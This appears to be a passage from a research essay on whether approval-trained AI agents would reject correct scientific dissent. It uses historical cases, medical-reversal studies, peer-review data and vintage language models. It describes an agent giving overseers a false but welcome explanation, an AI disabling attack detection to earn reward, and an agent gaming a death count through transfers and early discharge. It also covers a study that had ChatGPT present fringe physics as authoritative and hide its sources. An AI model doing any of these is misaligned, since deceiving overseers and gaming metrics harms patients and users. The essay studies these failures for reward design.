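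The advice might have helped with Levy, but not with the Paris editors, whose complaint was about the figures. The study also contains an awkward counterexample. James Lind's scurvy trial compared six treatments on twelve sailors, and only the two who ate citrus fruit recovered quickly. It needed no theory, yet the British Navy took more than forty years to act on it. Joseph Lister's antiseptic surgery, by contrast, won acceptance quickly. It attacked germs in the air above the wound, which suited believers in miasma and left the surgeon's hands out of it. (It also came after Pasteur had made germs respectable.)

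An approval-trained agent could learn the same tact. It might recommend that doctors wash their hands with chlorine but say the purpose was to freshen the ward's air, because its raters would prefer that reason. This would save women's lives, but the agent would have given the doctors a false explanation, and they might skip washing whenever the air smelled fresh.

According to Lynøe and colleagues, many professors who rejected the theory still adopted the washing. The decision model predicts this combination of denying the claim and approving the practice. But washing depended on dozens of students doing it properly, and after Semmelweis left Vienna the first clinic kept it up only half-heartedly. In his notes to the translation, Carter describes Semmelweis's successor, Carl Braun, as hostile to the theory and careless about prevention. Jadraque and Carter (2017), in *What happened at Vienna’s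 Allgemeines Krankenhaus*, credit washing with most of the fall in the death rate under Semmelweis. In 1854 the first clinic's rate returned to 91 per thousand, but the midwives' clinic reached 62 that year, so careless doctors can't be the whole explanation.

The professors might not even have given ratings that matched their beliefs. Joseph Späth, a Viennese obstetrician whom Semmelweis counted among his main opponents, had accepted Semmelweis's view by 1864. He observed that virtually all his colleagues had too, though few admitted it openly. An agent trained on their public ratings would have learned the position they were still defending, some years after most of them had stopped believing it.

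### Approving a practice without knowing why it works

In the comments on his essay "Thoughts on reward engineering", Paul Christiano, whose approval-directed agent began this line of work, discussed a similar problem with the computer engineer Wei Dai. Christiano described an action that reliably has good results, though finding out why is very hard. He asked whether an overseer who approves only of what he understands could ever approve of it. Dai asked why not, since the overseer can look at the results himself and the agent's whole explanation can be that the action works.

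Christiano replied that an overseer who accepts this is again vulnerable to an agent that knows more than he does. The action may only look good, and the agent may know why. In his example, an AI rewarded whenever its owner sees no sign of an attack on his computers could earn the reward by disabling whatever would reveal one. Yet Christiano didn't want overseers to refuse everything they couldn't explain, because an AI held to that rule couldn't use much of what it had learned, and less careful rivals would outperform it.

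Dai's answer is right on the figures for 1848. Klein did not need to know about bacteria to see that 45 women had died instead of several hundred. At 61 lives saved per thousand births, waiting for Pasteur would have meant about 210 more deaths a year in that clinic alone.

But the same records also support Christiano's view. In May 1841 the first clinic reported only 2 deaths among 255 women, one of its best months. Semmelweis estimated that the clinic had moved 60 to 80 women to other hospital wards that month, and its figures left out any who died there. If half of them died (a guess), the true death rate was about 15 per cent instead of 0.8. An overseer who approved of whatever lowered the reported rate would have approved of these transfers.

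Stang and colleagues checked whether transfers could also explain the success of 1848. The clinic would have had to transfer about 360 women who then died, eight times the number of deaths it reported, which they consider unrealistic. Semmelweis also said that the mass transfers had stopped by June 1847. Making this check requires some knowledge of how the hospital counted deaths, but no theory of childbed fever. An overseer can therefore approve of a practice without understanding why it works, provided he understands how the reported numbers were produced. Christiano's worry still applies when the AI understands the counting better than the overseer does.

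Dai's answer also assumes that the good results are visible. The Paris editors could see that fewer women were dying, but they couldn't tell whether washing was the reason. Comparing groups over the same period would have helped them more than an explanation of how washing worked. Klein could have had half the examiners in each clinic wash, or had the students and midwives change places for a few months.

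### Professors' ratings or ward deaths?

Suppose the hospital had instead lowered its agent's score for each mother who died. In 1846, before anyone had thought of using chlorine, such an agent could have seen from the yearly returns that sending every patient to the midwives would reduce deaths. At that year's rates, this would have saved about 350 of the 459 women who died in the first clinic. Professors would have rated the idea very poorly, since it would have left their students with nobody to practise on. They would have had a point, because a city also needs trained obstetricians, and a reward based only on deaths puts no value on teaching.

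An agent rewarded for reducing deaths would have had no motive to protect Klein's reputation or to prefer the miasma theory. It would still have had to think of washing and try it before the reward could reinforce it. It might also have given up too soon, because with washing in force, deaths among mothers rose from 1.2 per cent in July 1847 to 4.6 per cent in September. An agent that judged each measure by the latest two months could have concluded that chlorine had stopped working.

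It could also have credited the wrong measure. When the hospital halved the number of medical students, on the theory that they examined women too roughly, deaths fell at once, but three months later the benefit was gone. An agent scored during those three months would have learned to reduce the number of students and leave hand washing practices unchanged.

The worst danger is that the agent lowers the count of deaths without saving anyone. It could resume the transfers of 1841. It could turn away women who had been in labour for a day, since in the first clinic they nearly always died. Healthy patients went home by the ninth day, so it could discharge patients who might be ill on the third and let them die at home. If the score covered only mothers, it would have no incentive to protect the babies. Each would look like progress in the yearly table, but a professor doing his rounds would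 probably notice most of them and object.

The hospital could have closed some of these loopholes by recording deaths among all women who asked for admission, wherever they died, for six weeks after the birth, and by recording the babies' deaths too. It could have reduced much of the confounding by assigning women to clinics at random. With deaths counted that way, the agent would have had good reason to keep the chlorine in 1848, whatever Klein thought of it. Clerks would have had to track several thousand poor women across Vienna, which would have taken much more work than asking the professors for their opinions.

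## How often are dissenters right, and how well do experts pick them out?

The dissenters were right about ulcers, continental drift and hand washing, so an agent that sided with every dissenter would have passed a test based on those three cases. It would also have told investors in 1989 that cold fusion could produce power, and told the South African government in 2000 that HIV was harmless. Expert ratings will look worse than they are if we count only the correct claims that experts rejected, because experts also reject a great many wrong ones.

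### Dissenters who were wrong

The most useful comparisons are mistaken dissents that looked much like the correct ones at the time. In 1903 Prosper-René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. X-rays and radioactivity had both been discovered less than ten years earlier, so another ray was easy to believe in. Blondlot's evidence was that a small spark or a faintly glowing screen looked slightly brighter when the rays fell on it. Other French scientists soon reported seeing the effect, but leading physicists in Britain and Germany could not reproduce it.

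The bacterial theory of ulcers had once been in a similar position, with some doctors seeing bacteria in the stomach and Palmer, who used the wrong stain, finding none. Someone in 1904 who knew only that some people reported seeing N-rays and others didn't couldn't tell which group was mistaken. The American physicist Robert Wood tested the claim that year by visiting Blondlot's laboratory and, in the dark, secretly removing the prism that was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum. The observer went on reporting the spectrum. The silver stain would have passed a similar test, since a doctor who didn't know which slides came from infected stomachs could still have picked them out.

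Most physicists outside France doubted N-rays from the start, so N-rays count as a mistaken dissent only there. An agent trained on ratings from Blondlot's French supporters in early 1904 would have said that the rays were real, while one trained on ratings from German physicists would have denied it. The raters' nationality would also have mattered for continental drift, but in that case the more receptive group was right.

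Cold fusion, like Wegener's version of continental drift, lacked a plausible mechanism. In March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen called deuterium, using a palladium electrode. They reported more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. Physicists replied that no known process could push deuterium nuclei close enough together to fuse.

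But the physicists also had an objection they could check straight away. When deuterium nuclei fuse, about half of the reactions release a neutron. Fusion that produces one watt of heat should therefore release nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to kill anyone who stayed beside the apparatus for long. Pons and Fleischmann were in good health, and had reported only tens of thousands a second. Laboratories around the world tried the experiment within weeks. Some reported success and then withdrew their claims, and by early May a careful group at the California Institute of Technology had found neither extra heat nor neutrons. In November a panel advising the US Department of Energy found no convincing evidence of a useful source of energy. It opposed a special research programme, but was sympathetic to modest funding for well-designed experiments.

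Most physicists thought the cold fusion claim was almost certainly false, but many tested it anyway because the benefits would have been enormous if it were true. An agent trained on their ratings would probably have rejected the claim as very unlikely and recommended trying to replicate it, which would have been good advice. Before the tests had settled the question, the Utah legislature voted about $5 million for a cold fusion institute, which closed in 1991.

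Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, did far more damage. From 1987 he argued that HIV is harmless and that recreational drugs, and later the anti-HIV drug AZT, cause AIDS. He argued that HIV did not satisfy Koch's postulates, and he pointed out that many infected people stayed healthy for years. Both objections also applied to the ulcer bacterium, and very similar ones had come up in the dispute over ulcers.

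Haemophilia patients provided a way to check whether HIV was harmless. In the early 1980s, contaminated clotting products infected some British patients with HIV but not others, though all had the same disease and similar treatment. Among those with severe haemophilia, the yearly death rate stayed at about 8 per thousand in uninfected patients but had risen to about 81 per thousand in infected patients by the early 1990s. Recreational drugs can't plausibly explain a tenfold difference between two groups of haemophiliacs. Combinations of anti-HIV drugs also cut AIDS deaths sharply from 1996, which should not have happened if HIV were harmless.

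Researchers had therefore settled the question by 2000, when South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, appointed Duesberg to an advisory panel on AIDS. His government delayed providing anti-HIV drugs. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005 and led to 35,000 babies being born with HIV. They compared the number of people who got the drugs with the number the country could feasibly have treated, so the estimate depends on what they judged feasible. Even if the death estimate is three times too high, the delay still caused about 110,000 deaths.

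An agent trained on the ratings of AIDS researchers would have given Mbeki the right advice, but one trained on those of his own panel might not have, because he had appointed Duesberg and other dissidents to it. A 5 per cent chance that Semmelweis was right was reason enough for doctors to wash their hands. But a health minister who gave Duesberg the same chance would still have been 95 per cent sure that the drugs saved lives, and so would have had no good reason to withhold them.

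### The Galileo gambit

People whose claims experts reject often argue that they are probably right because experts also rejected famous dissenters, such as Galileo, who turned out to be right. In *The Galileo Gambit*, Orac (the pen name of the surgeon David Gorski) collects examples of this argument from alternative medicine. He notes that Galileo is a poor choice of hero because the Church persecuted him, not his fellow scientists, and that some people call the argument the Semmelweis gambit instead.

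Many theories that are now famous were rejected at first, but the gambit confuses the proportion of famous theories that were rejected with the proportion of rejected theories that are correct. Suppose experts reject 30 per cent of true new theories, which would be a rather bad record, and 99 per cent of false ones. If a theory had a 10 per cent chance of being true beforehand, their rejection lowers it to about 3 per cent. Rejection could count in a theory's favour only if experts rejected true theories more often than false ones, which surely wasn't the case even among the ulcer specialists.

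Orac quotes the writer Michael Shermer's claim that for every Galileo there are "a thousand (or ten thousand) unknowns" whose ideas never succeed. Shermer doesn't say how he arrived at these figures, and they are probably just a way of saying "very many". A proper count would be hard because most mistaken dissenters leave little trace, and some correct ones are missing too. If a correct theory never won acceptance, we would now count it among the mistakes or not remember it, so the historical record is weak support for Orac's confidence that the truth wins in the end. John Lykoudis, the Greek doctor who treated ulcers with antibiotics, would probably still be known as a quack if nobody had later grown the bacterium responsible.

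### When does it pay to back a dissenter?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts reject 1,000 claims, of which 20 are correct. An agent reads the evidence and endorses half of the correct claims and 5 per cent of the mistaken ones, which comes to 10 correct claims and 49 mistaken ones. The agent is quite discerning, since it is ten times as likely to endorse a correct claim as a mistaken one. Most of its endorsements are still wrong because 980 of the 1,000 claims are mistaken.

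Whether such an agent is worth listening to depends on how much harm its mistakes do. We can assign a gain of 100 to each correct endorsement and compare the agent with one that backs every dissenter and one that always sides with the experts.

| Agent | Correct endorsements | Wrong endorsements | Net result if a wrong one costs 5 | Net result if a wrong one costs 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backs every dissenter | 20 | 980 | −2,900 | −22,500 |
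| Backs claims selectively | 10 | 49 | +755 | −225 |
| Always sides with the experts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The selective agent breaks even when a wrong endorsement does about 20 units of harm. Above that, people would do better with an agent that repeats the experts' views, even though it misses all 20 correct claims. An unnecessary course of antibiotics is near the low end of this scale. Withholding HIV drugs falls outside the scale, because a wrong endorsement there does as much harm as a correct one elsewhere might do good.

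The result also depends heavily on how many dissenters are right. When each mistake costs 25, the selective agent loses money if 2 per cent of the claims are correct and makes money if 2.5 per cent are. Nobody knows the real share that precisely in any field. If Shermer's lower figure of one in a thousand were accurate, the agent would lose about 200 even if each mistake cost only 5.

The agent is much more useful if it recommends experiments instead of endorsing claims. Suppose it proposes a trial of each of its 59 favoured claims, and that a trial costs 2 and always gives the right answer. The trials cost 118 and find 10 correct claims worth 1,000, for a profit of 882. Testing all 1,000 claims would cost 2,000 and bring in 2,000, for no profit. Shermer is right that scientists can't be expected to test every strange idea. But an agent that can pick out the most promising 6 per cent is valuable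 even if most of its picks fail, provided that tests are this cheap. Trials of antibiotics were fairly close to that, but the decisive test of continental drift required a survey of the ocean floor.

### How often is established medicine wrong?

Nobody has counted how many rejected claims in a field were correct, but researchers have counted how often trials contradict what doctors already do. *A decade of reversal* (2013), by Vinay Prasad and colleagues, reviewed every original article that one leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 363 tested an established practice. The paper classed 146 of them (40 per cent) as reversals, meaning the practice was no better than a lesser treatment. Another 138 confirmed the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

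*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) repeated the exercise on a larger scale and found 396 reversals among 3,017 randomised trials, or 13 per cent. One concerned the tight thigh-length stockings that national guidelines recommended for preventing blood clots after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10 per cent of those who wore the stockings developed a clot in a deep vein, compared with 10.5 per cent of those who didn't. More of the wearers had side effects. An agent trained on expert approval would have recommended the stockings until the trial came out.

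The 13 per cent looks much lower than the 40 per cent mainly because its denominator includes trials of new treatments, which could not have reversed anything. Dividing by the trials of established practice alone is fairer. The same calculation is possible for *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, which covers cancer journals from 2009 to 2018.

| Review | Studies of established practice | Reversals | Share |
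|---|---|---|---|
| *A decade of reversal* | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* | 495 | 64 | 13% |

The share differs threefold between reviews, which suggests that it depends a lot on which studies they include. An essay in Science-Based Medicine suggests this may be because researchers are good at singling out the practices that deserve doubt, or because leading journals prefer to publish surprising results. Either would make established medicine look less reliable than it is.

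Some of the reversals are also less conclusive than the word implies. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as reversed if a trial failed to show a statistically significant benefit. Their list includes yearly mammograms for women in their forties, based on a trial with 160,921 participants. Breast cancer deaths were 17 per cent lower in the group offered screening, but the margin of error ran from 34 per cent lower to 4 per cent higher. The trial didn't settle whether screening reduces deaths, although a later review found that any benefit was small. Systematic reviews, which pool all the trials of a practice, had confirmed 53 per cent of the reversals. The rest had inconclusive reviews or none.

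A reversed practice doesn't show that a dissenter was right. In a reversal, experts had accepted something false, whereas the test of approval training concerns cases in which they rejected something true. Often there was no prominent dissenter, and recognised specialists ran the trial that overturned the practice. A treatment's failure also doesn't make any particular alternative more likely to work. If doctors are wrong that stockings prevent clots, everyone who proposes another method may be wrong too.

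Still, the reviews suggest that an agent should treat different kinds of dissent differently. Someone who had said "this standard treatment probably doesn't work" about every established practice in these reviews would have been right, by the reviewers' definition, between 13 and 40 per cent of the time, which is far more often than 2 per cent. This range applies only to practices that somebody thought worth testing, and it isn't evidence for new theories of disease. But it does mean that an agent whose raters punish all doubt about standard treatments would be wrong fairly often.

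### Do reviewers turn away the best work?

Peer review produces many expert ratings that researchers can compare with what later became of the papers. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2014) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals about ten years earlier. The journals published 62, and 757 of the rejected manuscripts appeared elsewhere. The journals had rejected all 14 of the most-cited papers, 12 of them without peer review.

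The three journals could have missed all of the top 14 papers by chance, because they accepted only about 8 per cent of the manuscripts that were eventually published anywhere. If they had picked papers by lottery, they would have missed all 14 about one time in three. Even editors who were twice as likely to accept one of the 14 as an average paper would have missed them all about one time in ten. The result suggests that editors had little ability to spot the very best papers, at least on a first reading, but it doesn't show that the journals were hostile to outstanding work. Fiona Godlee, who edited one of the journals, pointed out that a good biotechnology paper might not have suited a journal for practising doctors.

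Over the whole range of papers, the experts did better. Siler and colleagues found that manuscripts with more enthusiastic reviews generally got more citations. According to *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, manuscripts that one journal had rejected collected on average 40 per cent as many citations as the median paper in the journal that finally published them. Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, describes a study of economics journals in which David Card and Stefano DellaVigna found that papers with better reviews were more likely to end up among the 2 per cent with the most citations. Better reviews also predicted more citations among rejected papers, so the journals' prestige can't be the whole explanation.

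None of these studies measures whether the papers were correct. Scientists cite papers because they are useful, fashionable, or wrong in an interesting way, and many of the most-cited papers describe laboratory methods. Researchers have cited Pons and Fleischmann's first report on cold fusion hundreds of times, often to refute it. Rejected manuscripts also need not be dissents, and most are probably competent studies with uncontroversial conclusions.

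### Do experts mark down new ideas?

An approval-trained agent can still help a correct dissenter if its raters are willing to approve experiments they expect to fail. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied something similar in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. At an American medical school, they had 142 researchers judge 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related diseases. Each researcher scored 15 randomly chosen proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, which produced 2,130 scores. Evaluators and applicants didn't know each other's identities.

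A librarian assigned standard medical keywords to each proposal, and Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty as the share of possible keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature. After they adjusted for the topic, the applicant's record and features such as the number of figures, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel one. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth. Among the more conventional proposals, a little extra novelty raised the score.

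A gap of 2.67 points on a ten-point scale is very large, and there are reasons to be cautious about it. Without the adjustments, the penalty was only 0.25 points, which could easily be chance. Boudreau and colleagues consider the adjusted figure more reliable, and it stayed stable when they added further controls. But they could adjust only 689 of the scores. At about 14 scores per proposal, that is roughly 50 proposals, a small number for such a long list of controls. They also say they can't rule out that highly novel proposals really are worse on average, in which case the low scores may be accurate.

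Boudreau and colleagues' results on expertise are firmer, because they assigned the evaluators at random. Evaluators who had never published on the diseases in question gave scores 0.37 points higher than those who had. Across all the evaluators, the specialists whose work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest from it. The researchers think specialists give lower scores because they notice more flaws. General strictness would matter little for an agent trained by RLHF, because the same rater compares two answers and is strict with both. But a dislike of novelty would matter, because it would lower the score of only the more novel answer.

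The study also measures novelty rather than dissent. A proposal can combine keywords for the first time without contradicting any specialist. A dissenting proposal can also score low on this measure, as a 1984 proposal to treat ulcers with antibiotics might have, because papers on bacteria and stomach ulcers went back decades. If the novelty penalty is real, an approval-trained agent would learn to propose safer experiments, but the study doesn't show whether it would also learn to avoid old ideas that experts consider discredited.

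### A chatbot that sides with the fringe

Developers who worry that expert ratings suppress good ideas might want to make an agent more open to outsiders. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when that openness goes too far. Two physicists chose twenty papers from viXra, an online archive of alternative physics whose contributors mostly know how to write a normal scientific paper. Ten were on gravitational waves and ten were on the fine structure constant, which sets the strength of the electromagnetic force and which no accepted theory explains.

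The team then set up two custom versions of ChatGPT, running on GPT-5.1, and gave each a set of ten papers. They instructed the chatbots to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream physics, and not to give references that would lead readers back to viXra. They didn't retrain the model. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic, and the rest took a few more hours.

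The physicists asked 11 questions and marked the answers out of ten for correctness. Ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10 on every answer, and the altered versions scored between 0 and 2. One question was whether a simple formula gives the fine structure constant. Ordinary ChatGPT's answer was that no valid one exists, while the altered version answered yes and gave several. The altered answers were fluent and detailed, and the team members who weren't physicists said they couldn't have spotted the difference without help.

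The chatbots were following the team's instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary models drift towards fringe science on their own. Ordinary ChatGPT stayed with the mainstream, and Collins and colleagues say this is because mainstream writing dominates technical subjects on the internet. But unaltered models did make mistakes on other questions. When the team asked several of them to write up a supposed discovery of a neutron star with ten times the mass of the sun, only one or two pointed out that neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 suns.

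A chatbot that must treat ten viXra papers as authoritative is in much the same position as an agent whose raters are all viXra contributors. Both will support mistaken dissent in prose that sounds like an expert's. This is also a problem for any scheme that rewards an agent for the quality of its arguments regardless of its conclusions, because fringe papers can imitate the form of a good argument quite well.

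The marks came from mainstream physicists, so they are a form of expert approval. Collins and colleagues accept that viXra's supporters will say the papers may turn out to be right, but reply that someone could still use the same method to slip views into a chatbot unnoticed, whoever is right about the physics. That is a fair defence of their warning, but the marks still don't test whether a model can recognise a correct dissent, since a correct paper on viXra would presumably have got a mark near zero too. This limitation hardly matters for gravitational waves, because detectors have recorded many of them.

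### Counting both kinds of error

A fair test has to include correct and mistaken dissents together and report two figures. One is the share of correct dissents that the agent supports, which can be called H, for hits. The other is the share of mistaken dissents that it supports, F, for false alarms. If a fraction b of all rejected claims is correct, the agent's average result per claim is

b × H × gain − (1 − b) × F × cost

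The selective agent in the earlier example has H = 0.5 and F = 0.05. With b = 0.02, a gain of 100 and a loss of 5, the formula gives 0.755 per claim, or 755 per thousand claims. A contrarian that backs every dissenting claim has H = 1 and F = 1, so taking the right side in the famous cases is no longer enough for it to pass. An agent that always agrees with the experts has H = 0 and F = 0, and its score of zero doesn't show that it missed every correct dissent. Published results therefore need to include H and F alongside the total.

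The mix of cases in the test can also make an agent look more accurate than it is. Suppose the test contains 20 correct dissents and 20 mistaken ones. The selective agent backs 10 of the correct claims and one of the mistaken ones, so 10 of its 11 endorsements are right. In the population of 1,000 claims, only 10 of the same agent's 59 endorsements were right. The formula avoids this error because it uses a separate estimate of b instead of the proportions in the test. Since nobody knows b, developers should check whether the agent still does better across a range of values.

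The false-alarm rate, F, is harder to measure. The tolerable harm per mistake is half as large for an agent with F = 0.10 as for one with F = 0.05. Yet in a test with 20 mistaken dissents, the worse agent would back at most one of them about 39 per cent of the time, and so match or beat the better agent's typical result. With 400 mistaken dissents, the estimate of F would usually be accurate to within a percentage point or two. Lists of vindicated outsiders are much longer than lists of failed theories, which may be because collecting failed theories is duller than retelling stories like that of Semmelweis.

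Examiners should also judge the agent's answers by the evidence available at the time. In the first days after the Utah announcement, it was reasonable to give cold fusion a 5 or 10 per cent chance and recommend a replication. By the end of 1989, 10 per cent was too high. Supporting Blondlot in 1903 was a smaller mistake than still supporting him after Wood had removed the prism. With hundreds of claims, examiners can score the agent only on which claims turned out to be true, because lucky and unlucky guesses will roughly cancel out. With only a handful, they would also have to read the agent's reasons and check whether it noticed the missing neutrons or the difference between two stains.

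Each of the four possible responses needs its own count of errors in both directions. For experiments, the errors are recommending trials that weren't worth running and failing to recommend ones that were. Recommending a trial of a false claim isn't automatically an error, since the first attempts to repeat cold fusion were well worth making. For actions, the count should weight each mistake by the harm it did. Otherwise, prescribing some needless antibiotics would count as much as withholding HIV drugs from a country.

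Finally, the cases should be chosen by a rule that ignores who turned out to be right. Historians could list every theory of ulcers that the main textbooks of 1980 dismissed, and only then look up what happened to each one. Some will have no verdict because nobody ever tested them. Leaving these out would make the experts look better than they should, because experts largely decide what gets tested. A historian who left out untested theories in 1975 would have excluded Lykoudis's treatment, which was still untested eight years after Greek officials refused him a trial.

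## Can the test be run on real language models?

Even a well-chosen set of cases is useless if the AI already knows how each one ended. Every current chatbot was trained on text saying that bacteria cause ulcers and that continents move. If we show it Marshall and Warren's 1984 paper, it can give the right answer from memory, so we can't tell how it would treat a rejected claim when no one yet knows whether the claim is true. Researchers can try to make such a model ignore what it knows, or they can train a new one that never learned it.

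### Asking a model to forget

The simplest method is to tell a modern model to answer as if its knowledge ended in June 1984. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, measured how well three models follow such instructions. When a question was directly about a change after the cutoff, the models answered as if they didn't know about it 65 to 81 per cent of the time. When the later event mattered only as a cause of something else in the question, their answers fitted the cutoff 39 to 62 per cent of the time. The ulcer case is of this harder kind, because "What should this patient take?" doesn't mention bacteria, but the best answer depends on them.

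Asking the models to reason step by step often made them do worse. GPT-4o's success on the causal questions fell from 51 to 25 per cent, perhaps because reasoning led it to recall relevant facts from after the cutoff. Another prompt, which had the model restate its cutoff and then recall a relevant fact with its date, raised the figure to 66 per cent. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

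But even a moderate failure rate would ruin a test of dissent. Suppose a model has no ability to judge rejected claims and endorses 20 per cent of them, correct or mistaken. Now suppose it remembers the outcome in 30 per cent of cases and answers accordingly. It will endorse

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44 per cent of correct dissents

0.7 × 0.2 = 14 per cent of mistaken dissents

and will look three times as likely to back a dissenter who was right. If it remembered only 1 per cent of the outcomes, the two figures would be about 21 and 20 per cent, and nobody would be misled.

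### Models that never read the answer

A vintage language model is trained only on text written before a chosen date. The largest in wide use is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*). It has 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The developers trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They stopped at the end of 1930 because most later American works are still under copyright.

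Some later knowledge got into the training data anyway. Libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a book, and modern editors add introductions and footnotes to old ones. Levine and colleagues used software to remove documents that contained anachronisms, but talkie can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. A smaller version could name the American president of 1936 and his legislation.

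Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured this leakage in five vintage models, including their own TypewriterLM, which has 7.2 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. They questioned each model on 1,744 historical events from before and after its cutoff. A strict pass required the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question, while a relaxed pass didn't require the year.

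| Model | Events before cutoff, strict / relaxed | Events after cutoff, strict / relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version (1930) | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, best version on the strict measure (1913) | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 (1900) | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |

These leakage rates are far below the failure rates for prompting, but they understate leakage in the weaker models, because a model that can recall only 6 per cent of the events it was supposed to learn about will not recall many that leaked in. The events also came from Wikipedia's timelines, and a model that shows no knowledge of the Civil Rights Act may still have been trained on a modern footnote about Wegener.

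Luo and colleagues traced some of the leaks to a dating mistake that is especially worrying for a test about science. Their main source gives each item one date, which for a journal may be the year of its first issue. Later volumes of a journal founded before 1913 could therefore pass the filter. The *Lancet* first appeared in 1823, so under this rule its issue of 16 June 1984 would be dated 1823.

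The models' weakness is probably a bigger obstacle than leakage. On a set of harder grade-school science questions, where guessing would score about 25 per cent because most have four possible answers, TypewriterLM scored 27.9 per cent and talkie 35.6 per cent. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 51.6 per cent. Some of the questions may need later knowledge, but we can't expect a model that does this badly on school science to weigh Jeffreys's calculations against the fossils of Gondwana. If it rejected continental drift, we would not know whether it had deferred to the experts or failed to follow the argument.

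Part of the trouble is that machine transcriptions of old print are full of errors. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on conventional transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human ones, and that simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. They planned a model at the level of GPT-3 for the summer of 2026, and thought they could eventually gather enough text for one like the original ChatGPT. In September their page still had the April announcement.

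### Judges from the wrong century

A vintage model also needs a rater for its answers, and so far that has mostly been a modern AI. Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis (2026) used one to push a vintage model, GPT-1900, towards modern physics. GPT-1900 has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text. According to the model card for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla trained it on old physics texts and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles about observations that classical physics can't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal.

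A modern model judged the answers and supplied the reward. Before this stage of training, GPT-1900 favoured classical concepts. Afterwards it had some partial successes, although these are hard to interpret. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, according to the card, which doesn't give the maximum score and lists a later version as the best. Hla warns that the model should be expected to do well only on physics prompts.

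Hla's judge knew the modern answer, so its ratings reflected which guesses physicists would eventually accept, and the result should not be counted as a success for approval training. Physicists of the period would have given quite different ratings. Einstein explained the photoelectric effect in 1905 by proposing that light comes in packets, called quanta. When Max Planck and three colleagues recommended him for the Prussian Academy in 1913, they asked its members not to hold this idea against him. An agent trained on their ratings would have learned to avoid the answer that Hla's judge was meant to encourage.

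The puzzles also contain some hindsight. Someone chose them because they turned out to matter, and the model had to work out why nineteenth-century physics failed to explain the observations, while a physicist in 1900 first had to decide whether it had failed.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge for talkie, and rated how well talkie followed instructions. Talkie's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 during training. Using a modern judge is less of a problem here, because following instructions has little to do with whether continents move. But Levine and colleagues accept that the judge shaped the model's behaviour, and report that the smaller talkie answered in bulleted lists after this training. If a judge can unintentionally pass on formatting habits, it could also pass on modern views of Wegener. Levine and colleagues hope to use vintage models as judges in future.

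Luo and colleagues reduced the influence of modern models by building TypewriterLM's practice answers from words in its old source texts. Some influence remains because modern models still helped write the questions and select the examples.

### Inventing a theory and recognising one

Most of the interest in vintage models has been in whether they could make a great discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A proposal of May 2026, the Einstein Test, turns this into a procedure:

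1. A committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough and collects the knowledge that came before it.
2. The AI gets this material and a description of the problems scientists then faced, worded so as not to hint at the solution.
3. The AI can ask for experiments. A team of experts supplies the results if the experiment was possible at the time.
4. The AI passes if its theory is equivalent to the historical one or better.

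The third step would be very useful for testing approval-trained agents because it rewards asking for the right evidence. An AI that asked for a silver stain in 1954 would see the bacteria. But every case in the Einstein Test has a real breakthrough, so the test can't measure how often an AI would accept a false claim like cold fusion.

Tom Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that today's language models would fail Hassabis's challenge. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: deduction derives consequences from premises, induction finds patterns in data, and abduction invents a new explanation. Einstein had almost no data that contradicted Newton, so he had little to use induction on. He started general relativity from the thought that someone falling from a roof would not feel their own weight. Zahavy thinks a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive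 the rest of the theory, but could not have produced the assumptions, because it has no experience of a physical world in which to imagine falling. He argues from this single historical case and doesn't test the claim on a vintage model. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, reach a similar view of current systems after reviewing AI's contributions to physics. They find many accurate predictions and some new equations, but no new mathematical framework.

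Even if Zahavy is right, his argument has little bearing on the test of expert approval. The physician of 1984 needs an AI that can judge whether the bacterial theory might be right, not one that could have thought of it, because she already has Marshall and Warren's paper proposing it. By Zahavy's own account, language models are good at working out what follows from a given assumption. If bacteria cause ulcers, then ulcers should come back after treatment that leaves the bacteria alive, and they did.

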